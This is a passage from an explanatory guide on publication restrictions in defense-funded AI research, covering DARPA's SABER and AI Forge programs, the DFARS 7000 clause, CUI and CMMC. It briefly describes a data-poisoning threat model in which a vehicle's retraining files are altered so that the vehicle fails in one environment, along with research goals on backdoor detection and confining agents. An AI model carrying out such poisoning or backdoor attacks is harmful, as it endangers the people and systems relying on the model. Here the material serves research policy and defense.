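| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior and use them to predict failures | Build models that recognize their own uncertainty and defer to people | Make models resilient to poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that emerge over long interactions, without seeing inside the model | Track the origin of every component, including code that AI wrote | Defend against adversaries that probe a system and adapt |
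| Automate explanations and check that they are true to the model | Confine agents to secure environments that limit what they can do | Keep a group of agents working after an adversary subverts some of them |
| Explain the plans, tool use and memory of agents | Correct an agent's behavior while it is running | Protect systems that keep learning from new data |
| Evaluate AI systems that do scientific research | Design tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use | Create credible measures and standards of robustness |

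Many academic groups would work on these problems without a defense sponsor. DARPA calls the research "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies can all benefit from it before they build their own products. But DARPA also has military uses in mind. In the challenge on confining agents, for instance, it wants to stop an agent that works across several classification levels from leaking secrets between them. A university can study that problem with made-up secrets, and would have to do so to keep the work open.

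Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the program and negotiates a 12-month subcontract with each winning university, so the universities do not contract with DARPA directly. A university may submit one abstract per round, on one challenge. A governing council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. At the end, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. These details come from *About AI Forge*, a page of answers to applicants from GovSignals, the company that operates the program's online platform.

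The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, half the upper figure in DARPA's June range. The cap covers salaries, students and overhead but not computing, which applicants estimate separately. Only US universities and military academies can lead a project. They may partner with companies if Riverside approves, but national laboratories cannot take part.

According to GovSignals, all proposed work must satisfy the program's fundamental research requirement, so applicants do not choose between fundamental and restricted research. The visitor form for Pitch Day also lists "Fundamental Research" as the event's classification level. The program still requires the lowest CMMC level or its equivalent for information security, and it sets conditions on the nationality of project leaders. According to one answer, records about human subjects are not CUI merely because a university's privacy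 agreement controls access to them.

Project Ventures should also release their results under a permissive open-source license. The program encourages Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute software, including in commercial products. Teams can use a similar license if the government approves. DARPA told universities from the start not to respond if they could not accept shared intellectual property.

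A permissive license is a good sign for researchers, but it does not give them a right to publish. DARPA's request for information described sharing intellectual property "among AI Forge forum participants", a group that could stay closed. Under the license, the owner cannot forbid a participant to pass the code on, but nobody is required to release it. The license also does not affect whether a sponsor can ask to read a paper before the authors submit it.

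The answers from GovSignals include no publication clause. Riverside posts the request for abstracts only to forum members, so an outside researcher cannot easily compare its terms with SABER's. If the subcontracts follow Pentagon policy, the fundamental research requirement should rule out any power to forbid publication. The subcontracts could still require a team to give notice or send the sponsor a copy for comment.

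Universities may have little time to check. In June, DARPA asked them whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection. If they had not, it asked which terms caused the delay and gave publication restrictions as an example. Asking this could help researchers, because DARPA can avoid a dispute by leaving such restrictions out. But a university that wants to look fast and cooperative may be reluctant to spend weeks arguing over a clause. DARPA also asked whether universities could handle CUI and classified research, which is an odd question for a program of open research unless DARPA is considering what work might follow.

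The terms can't yet be judged by results, because in late August 2026 GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. The first round has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The program's front page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists no winners but shows a new agenda for the second round, with nine challenges instead of the original 15 and a fourth area called AI assurance. This area includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which DARPA previously put under interpretability.

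### Why the two programs differ

A project's subject matter explains little about whether an agency treats it as fundamental research. DARPA's SABER and AI Forge programs both deal with poisoned training data, for example. In the SABER solicitation, DARPA imagines an attacker who breaks into a data store and alters the files engineers use to retrain a vehicle's software, so that the vehicle performs well on the test range but badly in one particular environment. In AI Forge, DARPA asks for ways to train models that resist poisoning, and for tests that can reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the poisoned files. A SABER team and an AI Forge team could read the same papers and start from the same code.

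The difference between SABER and AI Forge is only partly one of attack versus defense. SABER teams build attacks and AI Forge teams mostly build protection, and a working attack is more immediately useful to an enemy than a working defense. But nobody can show that a defense works without attacking it seriously, as *The Attacker Moves Second* demonstrated on twelve published defenses. DARPA wants AI Forge teams to simulate "sophisticated, multi-step campaigns" by an adversary, so they will have to develop attacks too, and the program still expects them to do fundamental research.

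A project's closeness to a fielded system is a much better explanation. SABER's attacks have to work on real military vehicles and drones, and DARPA cites the risk of disclosing military performance as a reason for the restrictions. AI Forge plans to give universities cloud access to advanced commercial models, and its topics do not require a particular weapon. Finding a general weakness in such a model may matter to the military, but it does not measure how a military system performs.

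The type of performer also matters, though it partly follows from the same choice. DARPA needed organizations with security clearances for SABER because of the systems they would attack. For AI Forge it wanted university researchers, who are hard to recruit if they cannot publish. Because the two programs differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference matters.

The Pentagon's rule gives a rough way to separate fundamental research from other work. A company that received 6.1 (basic research) money to study poisoning in open models would be doing fundamental research, although it is not a university. A university that used 6.2 (applied research) money to measure how a particular drone fails under attack could lose its protection under the rule's exception, even if it did all the work on campus. In both cases, what is studied matters more than who studies it. Who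 does the work is decisive for ordinary applied research, where a university automatically has protection that a company doing identical 6.2 work lacks.

The intended users probably influenced the terms too. SABER is meant to give the government a toolkit for testing its own systems, which it can use without publishing. AI Forge is supposed to produce methods that competing AI companies will adopt. A restricted tool would be of little use for that, and a permissive license means each company doesn't have to negotiate separately with every university.

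An AI Forge project could still come closer to the conditions that made SABER restrictive. The program's sponsors include US Cyber Command and the special operations command, and the second-round agenda repeatedly refers to missions. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter from program manager Matthew Marge, reached AI safety researchers through the forum LessWrong. The people who reposted it welcomed the program because it would help alignment research get "deployed into government and military applications".

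A sponsor that likes a team's detector will probably want to try it on the sponsor's own system. The team should treat that trial as a new project, with a separate decision about whether it is fundamental research, and should publish the general method before the trial begins.

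## Prepublication review and publication approval clauses

If an agency decides that a project is not fundamental research, it usually adds a publication approval clause to the award, which bars the team from releasing anything until an official agrees in writing. A milder prepublication review clause lets the sponsor read and comment on a paper but leaves the decision to the authors. Universities routinely sign review clauses but often refuse approval clauses.

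### The Pentagon's standard clause

The usual approval clause in Pentagon procurement contracts is DFARS 252.204-7000, "Disclosure of Information", which contract offices call the 7000 clause. Montana State University's *Selected Troublesome/Unacceptable Clauses Related to Information Release and Foreign Nationals* traces it to 1987 and notes that many defense agencies include it in their boilerplate.

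The clause begins by barring the contractor from releasing "to anyone outside the Contractor's organization any unclassified information" about the contract or any related program, in any medium. Taken literally, this applies even to a student who describes the project to a friend at another university, and to an author who sends a manuscript to a conference's reviewers in confidence. The team therefore needs permission before it submits a paper, possibly months before publication.

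The current text, DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), has three exceptions:

- The contracting officer, the government official who signs and manages the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was "otherwise in the public domain" before the release. The word "otherwise" presumably stops a team from posting a preprint and then pointing out that the results are public.
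- The information comes from a project that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. The project must also involve no covered defense information, which is roughly CUI connected with a defense contract.

The contractor must request approval at least 10 business days before the planned release and identify the information, the medium and the purpose. The 1991 version, quoted in the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, required 45 days. The shorter notice period is of limited help because it binds only the contractor. The clause sets no deadline for the officer's answer, lists no grounds for refusal, and does not treat silence as consent.

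The rewrite of the federal contracting rules in 2025 and 2026 hardly changed these requirements. The Pentagon is revising DFARS in two stages, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley. It first issued "class deviations", which are instructions to contracting staff to use new text in place of the published rules from February 1, 2026. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, comes afterwards. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which the Pentagon revised for the second time in July, covers the 7000 clause. The clause keeps its number, October 2016 date and three exceptions.

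The instruction on when to use the clause is now at 240.372-3(a), under the heading "Safeguarding classified information within industry", although the clause covers only unclassified information. Staff are to include it when the contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". Much research on how to break AI systems "may be" sensitive, and a cautious contracting officer has little to lose by including the clause.

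### The written finding

The exception for fundamental research is the most useful one for a university, but the clause lacked it for most of its history. The Department of Defense (2013) added it in a rule that took effect that August, to carry out guidance from the under secretary. Before then, a university had to get the clause removed or ask permission to publish each paper, even if everyone agreed the research was fundamental.

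The exception applies only if the agency has negotiated the project's scope with both the contractor and the organization doing the research, and the contracting officer has then recorded the finding in writing. An email from the program manager is not enough. In guidance that accompanies the clause, the Department of War lets the finding cover either the whole contract or a specified part of the statement of work, and tells staff to document that choice in the contract. The officer has to make the finding when the project enters the statement of work, either before the award or in a later modification. A team that signs without a finding therefore can't simply ask for one when it has a paper ready.

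Getting approval to publish is hardest for subawardees. The clause requires the contractor to put "a similar requirement" into each subcontract, and subcontractors must do the same in theirs. A university that studies backdoors under a drone company's contract must send its request to the company, which passes it to the contracting officer. The clause sets no deadline for either of them.

The university's best protection is a finding that specifically names its tasks as fundamental research. Carter's 2010 memorandum supports such a finding, because in it he told Pentagon staff to keep a company's restrictions from passing down to university research. But the university has no contract with the officer who would make the finding, and the company may not think to ask for it.

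### The same restriction in other agreements

The 7000 clause is written for procurement contracts, but agencies and companies can copy it into other agreements. Defense manufacturer Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* contains a nearly identical version in which an "Agreement Officer" gives the approval. A university therefore cannot assume that an "other transaction" lacks the clause just because most contracting rules do not apply to such agreements.

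DARPA has its own wording for awards that are not for fundamental research. On its public-release page, DARPA forbids "dissemination or publication" of information developed under the award without written approval from its Public Release Center. This is a little narrower than the 7000 clause, though DARPA can still stop a paper. It allows the lead performer and its subawardees to share results with each other, and it does not cover everything about related programs.

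### One paper's route through DARPA

Suppose a university is a subawardee on a restricted DARPA project about attacks on cameras. Its researchers find a way to print patterns that still confuse the software in strong glare, and they want to submit a paper to NeurIPS. DARPA's *Public Release Submission Form* (2025) sets out what happens:

1. The university gives the paper to the company that leads the project, because only the lead can submit material for review.
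2. The company checks the paper against the program's security classification guide. It removes any CUI or export-controlled material and emails the paper to the Public Release Center.
3. DARPA's program manager certifies that the paper is technically accurate.
4. DARPA's public affairs office and its security directorate read the paper at the same time. They check it for policy, security and compliance with ITAR, the State Department's controls on military technology.
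5. The Public Release Center finalizes the case, and only then may the authors use the approved paper.

DARPA aims to complete reviews within 15 business days, but it starts counting only when the program manager certifies the paper, and it sets no limit on how long certification can take. On its public-release page, DARPA tells teams to submit requests at least three weeks ahead, which is 15 business days and leaves no time for certification. A team can ask for a faster review, but DARPA does not guarantee one.

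Some of DARPA's content rules are awkward for robustness research. Authors have to remove any mention of specific operational incidents, scenarios, theaters or adversaries, "even in historical or hypothetical contexts". Papers on attacks usually begin with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can do. Under this rule, the attacker can presumably be a generic person with a printer, but not a named country trying to blind American drones. DARPA also wants authors to write that a future capability "would enable" something instead of "will enable" it.

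Clearing code for release takes extra work because DARPA has a separate checklist for software, including source code, tools, documentation and data. The relevant agency staff must sign the checklist before the review begins. A team in a hurry may clear the paper first and leave the code for later, which would make the result harder for others to check.

Approval also covers only the item that DARPA reviewed. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors need a new review for their slides, even if every figure comes from the approved paper. They can speed up that review by pointing out the parts that DARPA has already cleared.

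### Possible outcomes and distribution statements

DARPA can approve the paper as it stands, require changes first, or decline to release it to the public. The Pentagon labels technical documents with one of six distribution statements defined in DoD Instruction 5230.24.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
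| D | The Pentagon and its US contractors |
| E | Pentagon components only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible defense office approves |

An academic author needs statement A to publish openly, and DARPA named its review system, the Distribution Statement A Request, after it. Papers under statements C and D can still circulate among defense contractors, and some professional meetings have closed tracks for such papers. For its 2026 symposium, DEPS, a society for research on lasers and other directed-energy weapons, had authors mark each paper as either public or limited to statement C. The large machine-learning conferences have no closed track. A graduate student whose paper is under statement D cannot show it to a future employer outside the defense world.

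### The conference deadline

Full papers for NeurIPS 2025 were due on Thursday, May 15. DARPA's timetable would have required the program manager to certify the finished paper by April 24. If the program manager needed a week and the lead company a few days, the university would have had to finish by about April 14. DARPA reviews only material in final form, without placeholders, so the team could not have left a gap for its last results. Machine-learning groups often run experiments until the last days before a deadline, and this team would have had to stop a month earlier than its competitors.

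Replying to reviewers creates a second problem. NeurIPS gives authors about a week to answer criticism, and reviewers often ask for new experiments. The replies then contain results that DARPA has not seen, and a 15-day review takes longer than the reply period. Authors could use only approved material, at some risk to the paper, or try to agree with DARPA beforehand on a faster procedure. At ICLR, anyone on the web can read submissions during review, so nobody could argue that submitting a paper there is private.

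A delay of this kind rarely prevents publication. A team that misses the NeurIPS deadline in May can usually submit to ICLR in September, but another group may have published the same attack by then.

According to its web page, DARPA does not require prepublication review of papers from unclassified fundamental research, whether the author works for the lead performer or a subawardee. But its submission form follows the Pentagon's budget-category rule, which exempts 6.2 (applied research) work only if it is done on a university campus. A nonprofit safety institute with 6.2 funding could therefore be exempt under the web page but not under the form. DARPA tells teams that are in doubt to check their contract, so the institute should have the exemption written into its contract.

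Publicity always needs approval, even for fundamental research. Safety researchers often announce a paper with a same-day blog post that explains it to a wider audience, and DARPA's release rules cover website content. If DARPA regards the post as publicity, the authors could release the paper immediately but would have to wait three weeks to publish the post.

### Why universities accept comments and refuse approval

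DARPA "strongly encourages" even exempt teams to send their papers to the program manager before publication. This is a very mild form of prepublication review, since DARPA does not claim any right to stop the paper. It still puts some pressure on teams, because the program manager may have a say in their next award.

Formal review for comment is common in company-sponsored research. The sponsor typically gets the manuscript a month or two before submission. It can point out its own confidential data or ask for time to file a patent application, and then the authors publish. Universities can accept this because the waiting period ends automatically and the authors decide what to do about the comments. If a "review" clause has no end date, or requires the authors to resolve every comment to the sponsor's satisfaction, it amounts to publication approval.

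Many universities have written policies against publication approval clauses. Under Stanford University's *Openness in Research*, the university should refuse any contract or grant that restrains it from disclosing the results, and should not accept a secret thesis for a degree. Work that the faculty's advisory board cannot fully examine does not count toward appointments or promotions. A young researcher could therefore spend two years on a restricted project with no visible output. Accepting a publication approval clause can also end a project's export-control exemption.

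The University of Rochester's *Export Controls Information* warns that the restriction may be in the request for proposals or a sponsor's cover letter as well as in the agreement. Stanford University's *Openness in Research Checklist* has staff look for secrecy terms in solicitations, award notices and nondisclosure agreements.

Sponsors have blocked publication of university research, as universities fear, though the best-known case involved a drug company. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a leading thyroid drug with cheaper versions and found them equivalent. The drug's maker had paid for the study under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish, and it kept the paper out of print until 1997. According to the University of California Academic Senate, the case led California's legislature to pass a 1996 resolution urging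 colleges and universities to refuse "gag" clauses.

A defense sponsor can make a reasonable case for requiring its approval before publication. A sponsor that can only comment can't stop a paper if the authors disagree, and nobody can undo the disclosure of a flaw in a drone that is already in service. Classifying the work would also stop the paper, but it would exclude every team member without a clearance, while an approval clause lets them all keep working. This is a good argument for the parts of a project that measure a military system.

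It is a poor argument for putting the 7000 clause on everything else. Unlike an official who classifies information, a contracting officer using the clause can refuse to approve a paper without being able to describe any damage that publishing it would cause.

### What the university surveys counted

The university associations AAU and COGR have twice tried to measure how often these terms appear. They called the terms "troublesome clauses". *Troublesome Clauses* (Hardy and McKeown, 2008) defines these as limits on publishing, on foreign nationals' participation without the sponsor's approval, or on other access to a project or its results.

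For the first survey, 20 universities, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, reported each such clause they encountered between August 2003 and February 2004 and updated their reports as negotiations went on. The AAU/COGR Task Force removed classified contracts and projects that companies paid for with their own money, which Reagan's directive does not cover, and analyzed the remaining 138 cases. Of these, 105 restricted publication, and the 7000 clause accounted for 47.

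The Pentagon was the source of 96 of the 138 cases. Only 19 of those came in direct awards to universities, and the other 77 came through companies. Similarly, 31 of the 47 appearances of the 7000 clause were in subcontracts from industry.

The 47 negotiations over the 7000 clause ended as follows:

| Result by March 1, 2004 | Cases | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| University accepted the clause as written | 18 | 4 |
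| Both sides agreed on different wording | 19 | 9 |
| University turned down the award | 3 | 3 |
| Negotiations still under way | 7 | 6 |

Two institutions accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances, so the total makes acceptance look more common among universities than it was. Most universities that received the clause got it changed at least once. Those that accepted it told the task force they had done so reluctantly and after long negotiation, in some cases because they judged the terms unlikely to harm students or faculty on that project.

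The associations repeated the survey with the same 20 universities in the second half of 2007. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reported 180 cases, 30% more than the first survey. Limits on publication and on foreign nationals were about as common as before, and almost all of the increase came from new kinds of restriction. Agencies were also putting such terms into grants and cooperative agreements, where the first survey had found very few. The Pentagon was again the largest source.

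AAU reported that the second survey's results helped prompt Young's June 2008 memorandum on fundamental research. COGR and AAU had asked the Pentagon to keep the 7000 clause out of contracts for university research altogether, but in 2013 it added the exception instead.

Neither headline total is a rate, because the universities reported only the awards that contained a restriction. The 138 cases could be a large or small share of their defense work. The surveys also did not follow awards after they were signed, so they do not show whether a contracting officer later refused, delayed or promptly approved a paper under any of the 18 accepted clauses. They could not count researchers who saw the terms and never applied, or authors who left out a result because they expected trouble.

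These 20 universities have experienced contract offices and enough other funding to decline an award. A small AI safety nonprofit may have neither, and the surveys included none, so the results may not apply to them. Both surveys also predate the 2013 exception, which makes them weak evidence of how often the clause restricts fundamental research today.

### Stanford's lawsuit over a confidentiality clause

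Stanford persuaded a federal judge that a publication approval clause in a research contract was censorship. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, offered the university a $1.5 million contract to test an implanted heart pump in patients. The contract required the institute's approval for any release of "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could harm the public or the agency. Stanford objected and sued in October 1990.

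In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Stanford. The government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan*, decided a few months earlier, in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid abortion counseling in family-planning projects that it funded. The Court reasoned that the government may choose what its money pays for. According to the Stanford University News Service, Greene found the confidentiality clause broader than the *Rust* regulation and held that it unconstitutionally restricted free speech.

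The clause restricted more speech than the rule in *Rust*, which still let a doctor at a covered clinic discuss abortion outside the federal project. Stanford's researcher needed permission to discuss the preliminary findings anywhere. Greene also found the clause too vague, since a scientist could not easily tell which findings were "preliminary" or might harm the agency. The Supreme Court had warned in *Rust* that the government has less room to control speech through funding at universities.

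The 7000 clause has similar weaknesses. It applies wherever the researchers speak, covers information about "any program related to this contract", and sets no standard for the officer's decision. A university could argue that it is even vaguer than the clause Greene struck down.

Under later Supreme Court cases, this argument is still available but uncertain to succeed. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a limit on what federally funded lawyers could argue for poor clients, because the program paid for the clients' speech and not for a government message. A professor's paper is not a government message either. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court rejected a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It held that the government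 may set conditions that define the program it pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside that program.

Both sides can use that distinction. A defense agency would argue that it is buying the research, including control over the results. A university would answer that its researchers publish in their own names and that a ban covering "any program related to this contract" goes well beyond what the agency bought. The agency probably has the better argument for withholding the measured weaknesses of a particular drone, and the university for publishing a general method it developed on public models.

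Stanford's victory is also a weak precedent. One district judge's decision does not bind other judges. The case involved a health agency that made no national security claim, and courts usually defer more to the government when it makes one. Since 2013, the Pentagon has also been able to cite the fundamental-research exception as evidence that the 7000 clause is not meant to suppress ordinary science. And a university that wants to follow Stanford has to sue its own sponsor, probably over one contract among hundreds, so most would rather negotiate.

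### The lifelong duty of people who held clearances

Unlike a contract clause, which restricts a particular project, a security clearance brings obligations that stay with the person. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Vietnam, had promised when he joined not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977, after leaving the agency, he published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for approval. Although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that he had broken his duty to the agency and had to hand over his earnings from the book.

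Officials call this system prepublication review, although it lets the agency forbid publication of classified material. More recently, five former officials argued that the agencies' rules were vague and allowed long delays, but a federal appeals court upheld them in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), and the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

*Snepp* rested on the trust that comes with access to an intelligence agency's secrets. It therefore does little to justify publication approval for ordinary university researchers, who have neither joined such an agency nor seen its secrets.

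Prepublication review matters more for AI safety researchers who have held clearances. The standard clearance agreement lasts for life and forbids holders to disclose classified information. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must ask before releasing it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a further agreement to submit any writing that touches on it, including fiction, for review.

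These duties apply no matter who pays for the research. A researcher could learn classified details of a vehicle's weaknesses while working on SABER, then leave and join an AI Forge team with no publication restrictions. If the new team found a similar weakness in an open model, its other members could write about it freely, but the former SABER researcher might first have to ask the government whether any of the paper drew on what they had learned on SABER.

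## Controlled unclassified information

Even if a university negotiates the 7000 clause out of its contract, it may be unable to publish part of a paper that contains controlled unclassified information (CUI). The clause restricts a particular contractor, but a CUI marking stays with the information when it passes between organizations. A project that involves CUI can also lose the clause's exception for fundamental research.

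### Where CUI comes from

By 2010, federal agencies had created more than 100 labels for sensitive unclassified documents, including the "sensitive but unclassified" label that universities complained about after 2001. In Executive Order 13556, signed that November, President Obama called these labels an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and ordered a single system to replace them. Under the order, officials are supposed to leave information unmarked if they have significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

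The National Archives oversees the CUI system. It issued detailed rules (32 CFR Part 2002) in 2016 and keeps a public registry of each CUI category and its legal basis. The Pentagon adopted its own rules (DoD Instruction 5200.48) in 2020, and DARPA told SABER teams to follow them when marking their proposals.

Part 2002 covers information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf. It excludes information that a university keeps on its own systems if that information neither came from an agency nor was produced for one. A robustness study that a university pays for itself is therefore not CUI, even if it could help an attacker.

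Far more people can mark a document as CUI than have the authority to classify new information. Under the Pentagon's instruction, whoever creates a document decides whether its contents belong in a CUI category, and that person may be a junior program officer or a contractor's employee. The instruction also requires the Pentagon to identify CUI in the contract and to mark any CUI it gives the contractor, so researchers should not have to guess. But the handling rules still apply if someone forgets the marking.

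A researcher who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, say when it expects to answer, and let the researcher explain the objection. It may not retaliate. The marking stays in force until the challenge is resolved. This process offers more than DARPA gives a team that disagrees with it about whether a project is fundamental research.

### How a marking limits release

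A marked document has "CUI" at the top and bottom of each page, and a box on the first page that identifies the responsible office, the category and any limits on distribution. Readers need a "lawful government purpose" but not a security clearance. An engineer at another contractor could have such a purpose, but a conference audience, a journal's reviewers or the users of a public code repository would not.

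Authors who want to publish marked material must ask the agency to lift the control and clear the paper for release, so in practice the marking works much like a publication approval clause. Agencies can restrict the readership further, for example to federal employees. The Pentagon does this for technical documents with distribution statements B through F.

A researcher who releases CUI may have broken the university's contract. The release is not in itself a crime, as leaking classified information can be, but some of the underlying laws, such as those on export controls, carry criminal penalties.

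### The categories closest to AI research

Most of the registry has nothing to do with AI, but three categories could affect interpretability or robustness research.

**Controlled technical information** is the Pentagon's main category for research and engineering data, including source code. It covers information that has a military or space application and meets the Pentagon's criteria for limited distribution, unless that information is already lawfully public. The first condition excludes very little, since an army can use almost any method that makes AI more reliable. The second matters more, because a detector tuned to the camera on a particular drone might meet it but a detector for openly released models probably would not.

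**Export-controlled information** covers technology on the government's control lists, and the registry has a separate entry for export-controlled research. Because of the fundamental-research exemption, this category mostly covers material a sponsor or company gives the team, not the team's results.

**Information systems vulnerability information** covers details that could harm an information system if disclosed. Robustness researchers look for such details, but the category rests on laws about the government's own systems, and the information must belong to the government or be produced for it. The category would include a report on how to get past the safeguards of a Navy chatbot, but not the same technique found by a university in a commercial model during its own research. It is less clear whether the category applies when an agency pays a team to attack a commercial model that the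 military also uses.

### Can the results of fundamental research be CUI?

The results of fundamental research normally can't be controlled unclassified information (CUI), although the Pentagon has kept some discretion to decide otherwise. Suppose a university has a 6.2 (applied research) contract to study backdoors in open models, does all the work on campus, and finds a new way to detect them. Whether the finding is CUI depends on four questions.

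1. *Did the university produce it for the government?* Under a procurement contract, the answer is probably yes. Under a grant, the university can argue that the agency only supported the research, in which case the finding falls outside the definition.
2. *Does a category cover it?* A program manager's worry is not enough. The obvious candidate is controlled technical information, because a backdoor detector has military uses.
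3. *Does it meet the criteria for limited distribution?* The Pentagon's rules on technical documents normally give the results of contracted fundamental research statement A, for public release. They make the same rare exception for military performance data as the budget-category rule. A method tested only on open models doesn't come close to that exception, so it should not be CUI.
4. *Has the Pentagon nevertheless determined that it is CUI?* If so, the university has to protect it, whatever the contract calls the project.

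The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) is the rule that set up the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' security. While preparing it, the Pentagon accepted that published and shared research cannot be safeguarded. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, welcomed this as "a significant victory" in EDUCAUSE Review's *CMMC Program Rule Finalized* (2024). But in its *CMMC Overview Update* (2025), COGR warns universities about another sentence in the rule. If the Pentagon determines that research is controlled unclassified information (CUI), its security requirements "will apply regardless of whether the contractor's work is fundamental research".

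The two positions are easier to reconcile if "fundamental research" refers to the project rather than its results, because a project can produce publishable findings and still handle a few controlled files. On that reading, the Pentagon meant only that calling a project fundamental research does not excuse anyone from protecting those files.

A sponsor could also read the sentence as permission to mark the findings themselves as CUI. That would conflict with NSDD-189, whose exception covers statutes but not executive orders. The university would have a good argument but would have to make it to the agency that applied the marking, and that agency could respond by deciding that the project is not fundamental research.

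### CUI as an input and as an output

A team can receive CUI from its sponsor or create it during the project, and the two cases call for different precautions.

Typical inputs are a set of thermal images from a military drone, the specifications of its sensors, or a report on how earlier attacks on the drone worked. The sponsor has already decided that these are CUI, and the researchers usually have no reason to argue. But they need to watch how much of the input ends up in their results. A chart of a detector's accuracy on the thermal images may reveal what the camera can and can't see. Model weights are harder to judge, because a model can memorize some of its training data. A team that trains a model on controlled images should get a written answer on the status of the weights before it promises to release them.

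The safest course is to do without the input. Public thermal images may be less realistic, but they are often good enough to develop a method. If the sponsor later tries the method on its own data, the researchers and the sponsor should agree beforehand on what the sponsor will report back, because even "it missed most of the vehicles at dusk" describes the performance of a military system.

An output becomes CUI if researchers create it while working for the government and it belongs in a CUI category. The measured failure rate of a named drone is the clearest example. The contract should list which deliverables the Pentagon expects to be CUI and state that the rest are not. If it contains only a general sentence that the project "may generate CUI", the students have to decide for themselves which outputs are controlled, and a cautious university will probably tell them to treat everything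 as controlled.

If a project needs both kinds of work, the university can put the controlled part under a separate agreement, with its own staff and computers. It also helps to name one person authorized to accept files from the sponsor. Otherwise, a program manager can email a marked document to a student, leaving CUI in an ordinary university mailbox.

### What it takes to hold CUI

The main security clause in defense contracts is DFARS 252.204-7012. A performer that handles covered defense information must follow NIST SP 800-171, which contains 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as two-factor login, staff training and monitoring. It must report a cyber incident within 72 hours and keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Any outside cloud service that holds the information must meet a federal security standard, and subcontractors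 that handle the information have the same duties as the performer.

Researchers in an AI group can't put a controlled dataset on the department's shared computing cluster, or paste part of it into a commercial chatbot, unless those systems meet the requirements. The association EDUCAUSE told the Pentagon that universities often do defense research in fairly open buildings that many groups share, sometimes with partners in other countries (Cummings 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Many universities therefore keep controlled work in a separate computing environment. Washington State University's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* describes one that the university rents from Amazon, with a price that depends on the project.

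CMMC adds a check on whether performers have actually done all this. It has three levels.

| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Checks as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic practices | Performer assesses itself each year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | Performer assesses itself; outside certification suspended |
| 3 | CUI in selected high-priority programs | Level 2 plus 24 more | Certification requirement suspended |

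The first phase began on November 10, 2025. From that date, a university without the necessary assessment could not compete for some defense research contracts, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025). A second phase, due a year later, would have required many organizations that hold CUI to pay an accredited outside assessor.

The Pentagon suspended that phase and all later milestones on July 13, 2026. The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and started a 60-day review. Contracting officers also had to remove outside certification requirements from existing contracts and open solicitations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). During the pause, a university with CUI still has to meet all 110 security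 requirements and assess itself, and the government can still inspect it.

The review received more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the Pentagon's task force had drawn up options that included clearer CUI marking and a narrower restart of the second phase. *CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, says these were only recommendations and the Pentagon had approved none of them, so universities have no new deadline to plan for.

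### The cost for a university

Most published cost figures are for small companies, but the Pentagon also made estimates for larger organizations, which include most universities. It estimated that a Level 1 self-assessment would cost about $4,000, a Level 2 self-assessment about $49,000, and outside certification at Level 2 about $118,000. The Level 2 figures cover three years.

These amounts cover only the work of showing that the security is in place. The Pentagon left out the cost of putting it in place because contractors with CUI have had to meet the NIST standard since 2017. For a university that has never held CUI, that cost is likely to be the larger of the two. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that the total for a small company can reach about $594,000. A university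 could pay less if it protects only a few computers, or much more if the project needs a large cluster for training models.

Cummings reports that managing and documenting compliance often costs universities more than the security measures. An AI safety nonprofit with one contract might reasonably turn down a controlled dataset because of this cost alone, since it can't spread the cost over dozens of defense projects as a large university can.

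If an organization reports a security score it has not earned, the government can also bring an expensive lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. EDUCAUSE worries that a permanent move to self-assessment would increase this risk, and has asked for protection for universities that followed published guidance in good faith.

### Why AI Forge asks only for Level 1

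AI Forge requires safeguards equivalent to CMMC Level 1, such as limiting who can log in, patching software and scanning for viruses. GovSignals equates these with FAR 52.204-21, a clause in the general federal contracting rules that protects federal contract information. That term covers information that the government supplies or a contractor produces under a contract and that isn't intended for public release. In an AI Forge project, it might include unpublished budgets, progress reports and plans for the next round.

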